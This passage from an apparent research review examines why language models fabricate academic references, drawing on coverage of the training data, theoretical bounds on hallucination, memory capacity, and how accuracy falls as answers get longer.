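| Artificial intelligence | 57.3% |
| Networking and internet architecture | 73.4% |
| Digital libraries | 80.2% |

Artificial intelligence and machine learning have far larger literatures than computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, but the models did worse on both. Grok 4 gave no valid references on artificial intelligence, but this explains only a little of the difference, since the average for that field would still be about 54% without it. The distribution of a field's literature may matter more. Researchers in complexity theory have relied on the same textbooks and classic papers for decades, while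 those in AI spread their citations over a fast-growing number of recent papers. Even when a field is large, the training data can contain little about most of its papers.

This would also explain why comparisons of whole disciplines sometimes find no clear difference in fabrication rates. Linardon and colleagues cite a study of GPT-3.5 that found similar rates in the natural sciences (27.3%) and the humanities (23.4%). Each discipline includes both famous and obscure papers, so its average rate doesn't show the difference between them.

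Xu and colleagues take the valid titles that models gave most often as signs of strong coverage. This is plausible for many fields, since the list includes Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" for information theory and standard textbooks elsewhere. But the most frequent valid title in software engineering belonged to a paper on using language models to generate tests that reproduce reported bugs, which is not a classic. The prompt for each field included a representative paper and a request for related references. Models may have copied that paper's title into their answers, which would not show what they had stored.

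### Other reasons a thin field looks worse

Thin coverage usually comes with a shortage of papers, and a shortage alone can lead a model to invent citations. Suppose a model can reproduce half the papers in any field. In a field with 1,000 papers, it can easily supply 20 real references. In a field with 20 papers, it can supply only 10, and a user who insists on 20 will get 10 invented ones. The average paper is equally well covered in both fields, so the difference falls under prediction 2.

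This problem affects both comparisons between topics. Linardon and colleagues note that there have been more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. Yet all three specialised reviews had to contain at least 20 citations. The review on binge eating disorder cited 13 real works and 11 fabricated ones, as might happen if GPT-4o had run out of suitable papers. The review on body dysmorphic disorder gave only 17 references and fabricated a smaller share. Reviews can cite papers other than trials, so the trial counts only suggest a shortage. Xu and colleagues used a stricter prompt, which told models to give exactly 10, 20 or 30 references with no explanations or apologies.

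Poor indexing could also inflate the rates, because a real paper that is missing from the databases looks fabricated, but this seems to matter less. When Xu and colleagues checked 400 supposedly invalid references by hand, only three turned out to be real works that databases had indexed badly. The sample pooled all fields, so the problem could still be larger in a few. Poor indexing also makes it risky to compare rates across studies. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* points out that some studies check references against databases and others against fixed records or expert consensus, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

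Citation counts only approximate how often a reference appeared in the training data. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, so they include more than a year of citations made after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The way Niimi matched references to papers may have strengthened the correlation, because a reference counted as real mainly if its title existed. As with the audit's near misses, an invented title can match an obscure paper by accident, and the remaining details will then be wrong. Such a reference looks like a poor memory of a little-cited paper even if the model had no memory of that paper.

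Counting documents in the training data avoids the need for a proxy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset of questions about little-known subjects, several other groups have since found that models remember less about obscure subjects. Studies of natural training data can't rule out every other explanation, because facts that appear often may also be simpler or easier to guess.

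### Training models on invented people

Researchers can rule out these alternatives by writing the training data themselves. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li created 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into short biographies by filling in sentence templates. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer a person's birth city from the other facts and could learn it only from the training text.

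In Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model answered questions about individual facts with over 96.6% accuracy when its training data contained several biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. With only one version of each biography, accuracy was 9.7%. Coverage therefore depends on variety as well as repetition. This is a problem for references, because page numbers and DOIs appear almost exclusively in reference lists, in much the same form each time.

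The researchers count each time a model meets a fact in training as one exposure. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) studies storage after 1,000 exposures and after 100. With 50 sentence templates for each of the six facts and any order of sentences, a person can have

$$50^6 \times 6! \approx 11 \text{ trillion}$$

different biographies, so even 1,000 exposures will almost never include the same text twice. Both settings are generous by the standards of real research. A paper that a dozen others have cited may appear in the training data only a few dozen times, and many papers have no citations at all.

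Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how small models, typically with 44 million weights, learned from similar biographies. They tested the models on new wordings, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. Learning went through three phases. The models first learned how common each answer was in the whole population. Accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a long time. Finally, the models began to connect people with their own facts.

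During the plateau, a model does nothing except fill gaps. If 200 birth cities were equally common, it would give each city a probability of 1/200 for every person, whoever the person was. Zucchet and colleagues calculate the best score that a model can reach without knowing anything about individuals. For a fact whose possible values $v$ have frequencies $p(v)$, the average prediction error at this point is

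$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v),$$

which is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The models' error settled at this level and stayed there through the plateau. A model beats it only by storing facts about particular people.

The plateau lasted longer when the population was larger, almost in proportion to the number of people. This suggests that a model needs a roughly fixed number of exposures per person before it starts to store individual facts. If each training step contains $B$ biographies drawn at random from $N$ people, then after $T$ steps the model has met each person about

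$$E = \frac{BT}{N}$$

times. When the plateau's length $T$ grows in proportion to $N$, the value of $E$ at its end stays the same. The number itself depends on the model and the training method, so it can't be carried over to GPT-4o or to references.

A larger population also gives a model more to store, so Zucchet and colleagues ran another experiment in which some people appeared much more often than others. The plateau became shorter, apparently because the frequent people helped the model develop a general way of using a name to find the facts that go with it. To test this, they took the attention patterns of a trained model, which control how it combines information from different parts of a text, and imposed them on an untrained model. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Once models could use names to find facts, how fast they learned the whole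 population depended mainly on the people who appeared least often. A model therefore learns rare people last, and training may end before it has learned them.

This is the causal evidence needed for prediction 1, because the researchers set each fact's frequency themselves, independently of how easy the fact was to guess or how well any database indexed it. The main limitation is that the models were tiny and learned only artificial biographies. Real models learn many related facts at once, which could make an obscure reference easier to store or easier to confuse with another.

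Zucchet and colleagues report that once the models had begun to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident in their predictions about people who had never appeared in training. This is hard to explain with a simple version of gap-filling. A model that only supplied what is typical would spread its probability over the common answers, as the models did during the plateau, and would be about as uncertain as it should be. Learning about some people made the models too sure about others, perhaps because the new names partly resembled names they had stored. Thin coverage still explains why the models had no answer, but not why they favoured one invented answer so strongly.

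A model can also lose facts it has already stored. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on data about new people, it quickly lost facts about the earlier ones. So a fact may not survive later training even if it appeared often in the pretraining data.

### What coverage leaves unexplained

Coverage is good at predicting which references a given model will get right, but much worse at predicting how often different models will invent them. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models the same requests, and their rates of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95%. The first column of figures includes runs with a search option switched on, and the second gives the rates without it.

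| Model | Invalid, all runs | Invalid, search option off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% |
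| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% |

Fabrication rates differed by about 81 percentage points between the best and worst models, but by only 51 between the best and worst fields, even though there were three times as many fields as models. Models also differed widely within a single field, such as hardware architecture, where DeepSeek's rate was 8.6% and Grok's was 99.2%. Even DeepSeek, which was strong overall, had rates ranging from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the leftover category "other computer science".

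Some of the variation between models probably comes from size. Several of the worst performers are small, including UI-TARS with about 7 billion weights and ERNIE with 21 billion, and Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at learning rare facts. Developers also choose different training texts, so a paper may be covered well in one model's training data and poorly in another's. Outsiders usually can't check this, because most developers don't publish their data. But size probably doesn't explain why GPT-5 invents references about three times as often as DeepSeek, and nothing published shows that GPT-5's training data contained fewer papers.

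The request itself also matters. In the 2026 audit, where models were told to cite only papers they were confident existed, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick had similar fabrication rates on either count. When Xu and colleagues demanded a fixed number of references, DeepSeek's rate was 14% and Llama's was 46%. What each model had stored should not have changed between the studies. The studies covered different topics and matched titles differently, but those differences applied to both models, and Llama did much worse than DeepSeek only when a fixed number was demanded.

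## Does the statistics of training make some invention unavoidable?

Thin coverage makes fabrication more likely, but that doesn't show that every model has to invent. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that, for one class of facts, a model that predicts text well, in a precise sense, must state some falsehoods even if its training data contains no errors.

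The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read it can't work out whether it is true. But a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 < 120,523 without having seen that inequality. References are mostly arbitrary in this sense, because the facts of sleep research don't determine who published which paper in 2019.

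### Estimating what a sample has missed

The proof starts from an old problem in statistics. Suppose that somebody collects 10,000 mentions of facts from a large body of text, and 2,000 of the facts turn out to be singletons. How likely is the next mention to concern a fact that isn't in the collection? Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of singletons by the number of mentions:

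$$\frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 20\%.$$

We can see why this works by shuffling the 10,000 mentions. Each is equally likely to end up last, so there is a 20% chance that the last one concerns a singleton, a fact that the other 9,999 don't contain. The chance that mention number 10,001 concerns a new fact is almost the same, because it has 10,000 mentions before it instead of 9,999. The argument assumes that the mentions are independent draws from the same source, but it doesn't require knowing how many facts exist or how common each one is.

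Statisticians call this 20% the missing mass. It is a share of future mentions, not of facts, so it could be made up of a million unseen facts that are each rarely mentioned.

### From missing facts to false ones

Kalai and Vempala apply the Good–Turing estimate to training data under four simplifying assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- The training data contains only true statements.
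- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- The training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be.

The model must also be calibrated. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of one in 10,000, those statements together should make up 10% of new text. This is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would be perfectly calibrated even though its probabilities would not distinguish true statements from false ones.

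In the example, 20% of new mentions concern unseen facts. A calibrated model therefore has to put about 20% of its own probability on statements outside its training data. It can't tell which of these are true, and almost all of them are false, so nearly the whole 20% goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability,

$$h \ge \frac{n_1}{n} - m - 300r - \frac{6.2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $n_1$ is the number of singletons and $n$ is the number of training documents. The model's miscalibration, $m$, runs from 0 to 1, and $r$ is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. With 10,000 documents the last term is 0.062, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 14% of the time if $r$ were negligible. With the amounts of text developers use in practice, the last term is almost zero.

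The condition on $r$ is stricter than it looks. The earlier example of night-shift nurse research had 300 papers and 40,000 combinations of surname, journal and year, which makes $300r$ greater than 2 and the bound uninformative. If each combination could also have any of 1,000 titles, there would be 40 million possible references and $300r$ would fall to about 0.002. Real titles vary far more, so complete references easily meet the condition.

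Kalai and Vempala also show that the floor can't be much higher in general. In this example, a simple program they describe would repeat a random training fact 80% of the time and pick a random unseen statement the other 20%. Its output is very nearly calibrated and is false at most 20% of the time.

This result does not depend on writing one token at a time. The same bound would apply to a system that composed an entire reference at once, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token.

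### Testing the bound and its assumptions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 entries from a film database, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often entries were repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share of singletons because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

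The direction of the result supports the theory, but the experiment also changed the number of different facts in the training data. With no singletons, 10,000 entries can contain at most 5,000 different facts, while with only singletons they contain 10,000. A bigram model splices entries together whenever they share an item, and more distinct entries give it more to splice. Some of the rise may therefore come from the crude model rather than the missing mass.

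The fourth assumption is the least realistic for research. An unseen reference that puts a sleep researcher in a sleep journal is more likely to be real than one that puts her in a journal of medieval history. Kalai and Vempala allow for this in a weaker version of the theorem. If the likeliest unseen statements are up to 100 times as likely as the average one to be true and to appear in text, the term $300r$ becomes 100 times as large. In the example with 1,000 titles, it would reach about 0.2 and cancel the whole 20%, but with a realistic variety of titles it would still be tiny.

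Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumption a model could also almost never make a discovery, meaning a true statement it hadn't read. They assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible candidates. If half the candidates are true, a model that generates them should make one discovery for every hallucination. In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more singletons recovered more results that were absent from their training data. Guessing is much less likely to succeed for references, because a chemical formula can follow from the properties of its elements, while a plausible combination of title, author list and journal almost never matches a real paper.

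### Why the bound says little about references

Kalai and Vempala don't claim that their theorem explains fabricated citations. Publications usually appear in many places because authors want people to find their work. Even a paper that nobody cites is often listed on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Works that appear repeatedly in the training data are not singletons, so the theorem gives no statistical reason to expect a model to get them wrong.

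There are exceptions, such as a paper so new that only one page mentions it. But *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the theorem, separates whether a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from how often it must do so. Some hallucination is unavoidable once the missing mass exceeds the error terms, and its frequency depends on the size of the missing mass. A few new or obscure papers could make some invention unavoidable without coming close to explaining why GPT-3.5 fabricated more than half of its citations on well-known topics.

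The answer also depends on what counts as one fact. A paper's title might appear in 50 documents and its page numbers in only one. The bound would then apply to the page numbers but not the title, which makes the theorem more relevant to corrupted citations than to fabricated ones. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. That would affect copies of the same index entry more than citations in different papers, because the papers aren't duplicates of each other.

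Kalai and Vempala's theorem also concerns text that a model writes without a prompt, in a world that doesn't change. A user who demands 20 recent papers on a rare disorder is asking for something different from a random sample of the training data. The theorem doesn't predict the hallucination rate on such requests, which can be much higher than its bound.

### From recognising true statements to writing them

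A later theorem covers more causes of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect writing true statements with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or not. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ the number in each. The classification test draws half its statements from the training distribution, where all are valid, and picks the other half evenly from the errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

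$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in the model's output and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of real text that those statements make up.

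To illustrate the terms, suppose that only ten real references exist, all equally common, alongside 1,000 plausible false ones. A model has learned eight of the ten. It gives each of these a probability of 10% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other 1,002 references, which get about 0.02% each. The threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, so the model labels the eight references valid and everything else an error.

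The model's only mistakes on the test are the two real references that it hasn't learned. They make up 20% of the valid half, so its error rate is 10%. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is 1%. Calibration is perfect at this threshold, because the eight references have 80% of the model's probability and also make up 80% of real text. The bound is therefore

$$2 \times 10\% - 1\% - 0\% = 19\%.$$

The model's actual rate of false references is just under 20%, because it has to assign the leftover probability to something, and 1,000 of the 1,002 available options are false.

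Calibration is a reasonable assumption after pretraining. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor and scaling the rest down to match would improve its predictions. Pretraining makes such improvements where it can, so $\delta$ should be small.

This inequality says that poor classification leads to false output, but it doesn't say why the classification is poor. Missing information is one cause. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the singleton bound that allows for prompts and for abstentions in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guarantee needs a lot of data. It subtracts an error term of

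$$\frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is 0.90 for $N = 10{,}000$ training examples and still 0.12 for a million. The earlier example with 10,000 mentions illustrates Good–Turing estimation, but it is much too small for this version of the bound.

A poor model can also cause errors, even when nothing is missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but the previous two words are "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however often it is trained on them.

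The *Nature* version puts fabricated citations under this second heading. Kalai and colleagues expect few references to be singletons. They suggest, without measuring it, that neural networks represent references poorly, since a network is less reliable than a database built from the same training data. This fits the gap-filling account, which places the gap in what the model has stored rather than in its training data.

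### Could a model store every reference?

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one reason for such gaps. A rough calculation can test this. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 20 bits can pick out one of about a million. The following figures are assumptions for a typical journal article:

| Part of the reference | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
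| Title | 80 characters at 1 bit each, since most letters are easy to predict | 80 |
| Authors | Three people, each one of about a million | 60 |
| Journal | One of about 32,000 | 15 |
| Year | One of 32 | 5 |
| Volume, issue and pages | One of about 32,000 combinations for that journal and year | 15 |
| DOI | One of about a million endings | 20 |
| Total | | 195 |

Rounded up, that is 200 bits per reference. Assume also that 300 million works have been indexed. Storing them all would take

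$$300 \text{ million} \times 200 = 60 \text{ billion bits}.$$

Published estimates of how much a model can store are usually given per parameter, or weight. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A more recent estimate is about 3.6 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses stored facts to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. At 2 bits per parameter, every reference would fit into 30 billion parameters.

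DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, enough to store 1.2 trillion bits. The full catalogue of references would take up 5% of that. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 70 million references if it stored nothing else. By this estimate, the largest models could store the whole literature, but small ones can't.

The estimate for large models is a best case, because the facts behind the 2-bit figure appeared in training far more often than most papers do. A model also has to store grammar, programming languages and everything else in its training data. If DeepSeek-V3 used 1% of its capacity for references instead of 5%, it could hold only one in five of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a more pessimistic calculation, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take 100 passes through the data and about 1,000 billion parameters,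 more than DeepSeek-V3 has.

Capacity may therefore limit how many references small models can memorize, but it is probably not the main limit for large models. Training does little to make large models memorize references, because getting a page number right in an obscure citation improves their predictions very slightly, and only in the rare cases where that citation appears.

### Why limited memory leads to false positives

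Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why a model that runs out of space might accept false statements instead of forgetting some facts and treating them as unknown. They consider a model that has to judge whether a statement belongs to a fixed set of known facts. To make the task easier, they count every statement outside the set as false. The model never has to guess about unseen truths, so the Good–Turing argument doesn't apply and the only difficulty is limited memory.

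Computer scientists have long studied this problem, known as membership testing. A program can save space by storing a short code for each item in the set and accepting anything whose code matches. It then accepts every item in the set, but also some others whose codes happen to match. Longer codes make these false matches rarer.

Guo and Li prove that this pattern of errors is the most efficient one when facts are very rare among plausible statements and a standard measure, log loss, scores the model's confidence. The best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence. It also gives that confidence to a fraction $q$ of the false statements, and rejects the rest outright. The memory needed per fact is

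$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}.$$

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts only one false statement in 1,024, but false statements are numerous. Among the 40 million possible references on night-shift nurses, it would accept about 39,000 false ones along with the 300 real ones. No confidence threshold can separate these false references from the real ones, because the model assigns both the same confidence.

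The theory also implies that a model would need unlimited memory to remove every false positive without rejecting all the facts too, but only as the number of plausible statements grows without limit. A finite set requires finite memory. For example, an exact list of the 300 papers among 40 million possibilities would take about 18 bits per paper.

Guo and Li checked the prediction by training tiny models on 15,145 random strings of letters. The models recognised real strings, but they also gave high confidence to some they had never seen. When training put more weight on recognising facts, false positives rose sharply. In another experiment, Guo and Li adapted the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had the same publisher prefixes as real ones. The model needed 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum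 for its error rate, and it did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers. Knowing the format of ISBNs evidently didn't help it remember which ones were real.

This gap differs from a blank because the model has stored something about every fact, but too little to rule out similar ones. That may help explain why the models in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment became overconfident about people who never appeared in training. But the theorem is about judging statements, not writing them. A chatbot doesn't generate references by picking evenly from everything it would accept, so $q$ isn't its fabrication rate.

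### How a model can avoid inventing

None of these results shows that a chatbot has to fabricate citations, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Including abstentions in the training data isn't enough to escape the bound for pretrained models, because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the text it learned from. Developers can train a model to abstain more often, but whether they do depends partly on how tests are graded, and most give no credit for abstaining.

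Invention is avoidable if we drop the assumption that the model is calibrated. In the toy example, suppose the model split all its probability equally among the eight references it had learned (12.5% each). It would never cite a false reference. The miscalibration term $\delta$ would rise from 0 to 20%, and the bound would drop to −1%, which rules out nothing. The model would be a better source of citations, though it would predict real text less well because the other two references also appear there.

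Post-training can make this kind of trade. Kalai and colleagues conclude from their theory that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and much less so after post-training, though choosing between four answers is not the same as generating references. Losing calibration doesn't automatically reduce hallucination, because a model can also become too confident in its inventions.

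Miao and Kearns made this trade deliberately. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about facts they had already learned. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, although the improvement was statistically significant in only six of the eight configurations they tried.

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for anything else. It is useless as a general predictor of text, though, because it gives no probability to a sentence that isn't in its database. A program could likewise avoid inventing citations by returning only entries from a fixed list of real publications, or nothing.

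## Why do errors increase as the output gets longer?

A long answer usually contains more false statements than a short one, even if every sentence is equally likely to be wrong. Under Prediction 2, the share of false statements should also rise, but only when a user asks for more information than the model has stored.

Researchers have considered three explanations for why errors might increase as the output gets longer. The first is error propagation. A model continues from its own text, so an early mistake may make later ones more likely. The second is that a long context itself causes errors, because the model has more preceding text to take into account, whether or not that text is true. The third is facts exhaustion, the hypothesis that a model runs out of reliable knowledge during a long answer and continues with less reliable material. This is the gap-filling account applied to a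 whole answer. Under the other two explanations, a model could get a fact wrong despite having stored it.

### Measuring accuracy in a long answer

Most experiments measure factual precision, the share of checkable statements in an answer that are true. An answer with 45 true statements out of 50 has a precision of 90%. Omissions don't lower the score, so an answer with only one statement scores 100% if that statement is true.

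Checking thousands of statements by hand is slow, so researchers use software. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. From "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942", it might extract that Ford is American, that he is an actor, and that he was born on July 13, 1942. The software then compares each fact with a source. FActScore, a tool from 2023, uses a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects true facts that are missing from that page. SAFE, from 2024, runs five Google searches for every fact.

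In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool called BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails. They also had three people judge 786 atomic facts from biographies, using any online source, and compared each tool's verdicts with the majority's.

| Tool | Agreement with people | Time per answer | Cost per answer |
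|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | 0.7 minutes | $0.02 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | 28.7 minutes | $0.49 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | 7.2 minutes | $0.07 |

BAFE still disagrees with people on about one fact in ten, while the effects of length are only a few percentage points. Its mistakes distort the comparison only if they are more common at some lengths than others. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, which are harder to find online, so BAFE may reject more true statements in them and exaggerate the decline in accuracy.

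### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and changed only the requested length. At about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were true. That share fell to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. The decline was smaller, from 98.1% to 96.9%, for 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

These averages understate the change, because the 500-word figure includes the accurate material that a short answer would also contain. Suppose that the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, and that the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word one. The other 400 words then have a precision of

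$$\frac{500 \times 90.5 - 100 \times 94.5}{400} \approx 89.5\%.$$

The error rate in the added text is 10.5%, nearly twice the 5.5% in the short biographies. The same method gives error rates of 10.1% for the second hundred words and 10.6% for the last three hundred, so almost all of the increase comes right after the first hundred words. If errors kept accumulating, or if every extra sentence of context did harm, the error rate should have kept rising. This is only a rough argument, because GPT-4o doesn't write a long biography by extending a short one, and it may spread its best-known facts over the whole text.

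### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can make a mistake and then invent support for it. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained the answer afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

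When Zhang and colleagues asked about the false claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. These percentages may overstate the models' ability to spot false claims, because the check included no true claims to show how often the models would have wrongly rejected those too. Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on questions about senators and most of the others. Much of the problem therefore came from answering before reasoning.

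A reference can go wrong in a similar way. In the constructed example about night-shift nurses, once the model had written "Larsen", it had to fit the rest of the reference to that name. But yes/no puzzles don't show whether one false statement in a biography, or one invented reference in a list, makes the next one more likely.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues planted errors in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and had the model continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth to July 14, 1943. Precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across all the text after the first sentence. But the planted errors were mild. The altered sentences were still 83% accurate, and hardly anything else in an actor's biography depends on his exact birthday. Precision might have fallen more if the first sentence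 had given Ford the wrong profession.

Zhao and colleagues also measured whether false statements cluster. Within each biography, they calculated the correlation between one fact being false and the next being false. It was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, but close to zero for facts further apart. They conclude that error propagation exists but is weak and short-lived.

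A correlation of 0.1 is less trivial than it looks, because errors are rare. Let $p$ be the overall share of false facts and $r$ the correlation between neighbours. If each fact depends only on the one before it, then

$$P(\text{false after false}) = p + r(1 - p), \qquad P(\text{false after true}) = p - rp.$$

With $p = 9.5\%$ and $r = 0.1$, a fact is false 18.6% of the time after a false one, more than double the 8.6% after a true one.

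Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, interprets similar numbers in the opposite way. In the Qwen3 family of models, a claim that followed a false one was more likely to be false than a claim that followed a true one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the one with 8 billion weights. Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball, and faster in bigger models. But in the 8-billion model, 29% of claims were false after a true claim and about 50% after a false one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, close to what Zhao and colleagues found for a Llama model of the same size.

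Neither correlation shows that the first error caused the second. Neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence and concern the same part of somebody's life, so gap-filling can also produce clusters of errors. For example, a model that doesn't know where a person went to school may invent the school, the town and the year of graduation, three errors with the same cause.

Chakrabarti's other main result is that false claims become more common towards the end of a response. The following table gives results for the Qwen3 models on questions about a wide range of subjects. The first and last columns of figures come from the paper, and the middle two are approximations calculated from them.

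| Model size (weights) | False at the start | False at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 72% | 9 | 13.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 57% | 19 | 48.5% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49% | 23 | 86.6% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 42% | 20 | 96.6% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34% | 15 | 82.1% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28% | 17 | 152.8% |

The claim that bigger models are less reliable is based on the relative rise in error rate as answers get longer. The smallest model's error rate can't rise much in relative terms, because nearly two-thirds of its early claims are false. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the model with 4 billion weights. The largest model is also more accurate at the end of its answers than the two smallest are at the start.

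Running out of well-known facts would produce the same pattern, because a larger model has more of them to put first, so the contrast with its later material should be greater. Chakrabarti tried to isolate the effect of earlier errors by comparing each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. After a first false claim, the software made the weaker model less likely to choose tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This cut false claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. The method was designed to leave the average disagreement unchanged, but it still uses the stronger model's knowledge to decide which tokens to discourage, so the improvement could come from that knowledge rather than from interrupting a chain of errors. A version of Claude with web search judged all the claims, and Chakrabarti has not yet checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

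### Does a long context do harm by itself?

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of context by having GPT-4o write two sections about the same person. The first covered early life or personal life and ran from about 100 to 500 words. They measured precision only in the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. When the first section was about early life, the precision of the career section was 92.50% after the shortest version and 92.26% after about 400 words. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%.

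This result is also evidence against error propagation. GPT-4o almost certainly made more false statements when the first section was longer, but the career section was no less accurate. However, the test covered only a few hundred words, so the result may not hold for a literature review, which can run to several thousand.

Both effects appear in tasks that require calculation. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on problems such as multiplying two matrices. A program generates each problem and its only correct answer, so running out of memorized facts can't explain the later errors. They altered the answers partway through to separate two causes of these errors. Earlier mistakes led to more mistakes, and accuracy also fell as the answer grew,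 though only up to a limit.

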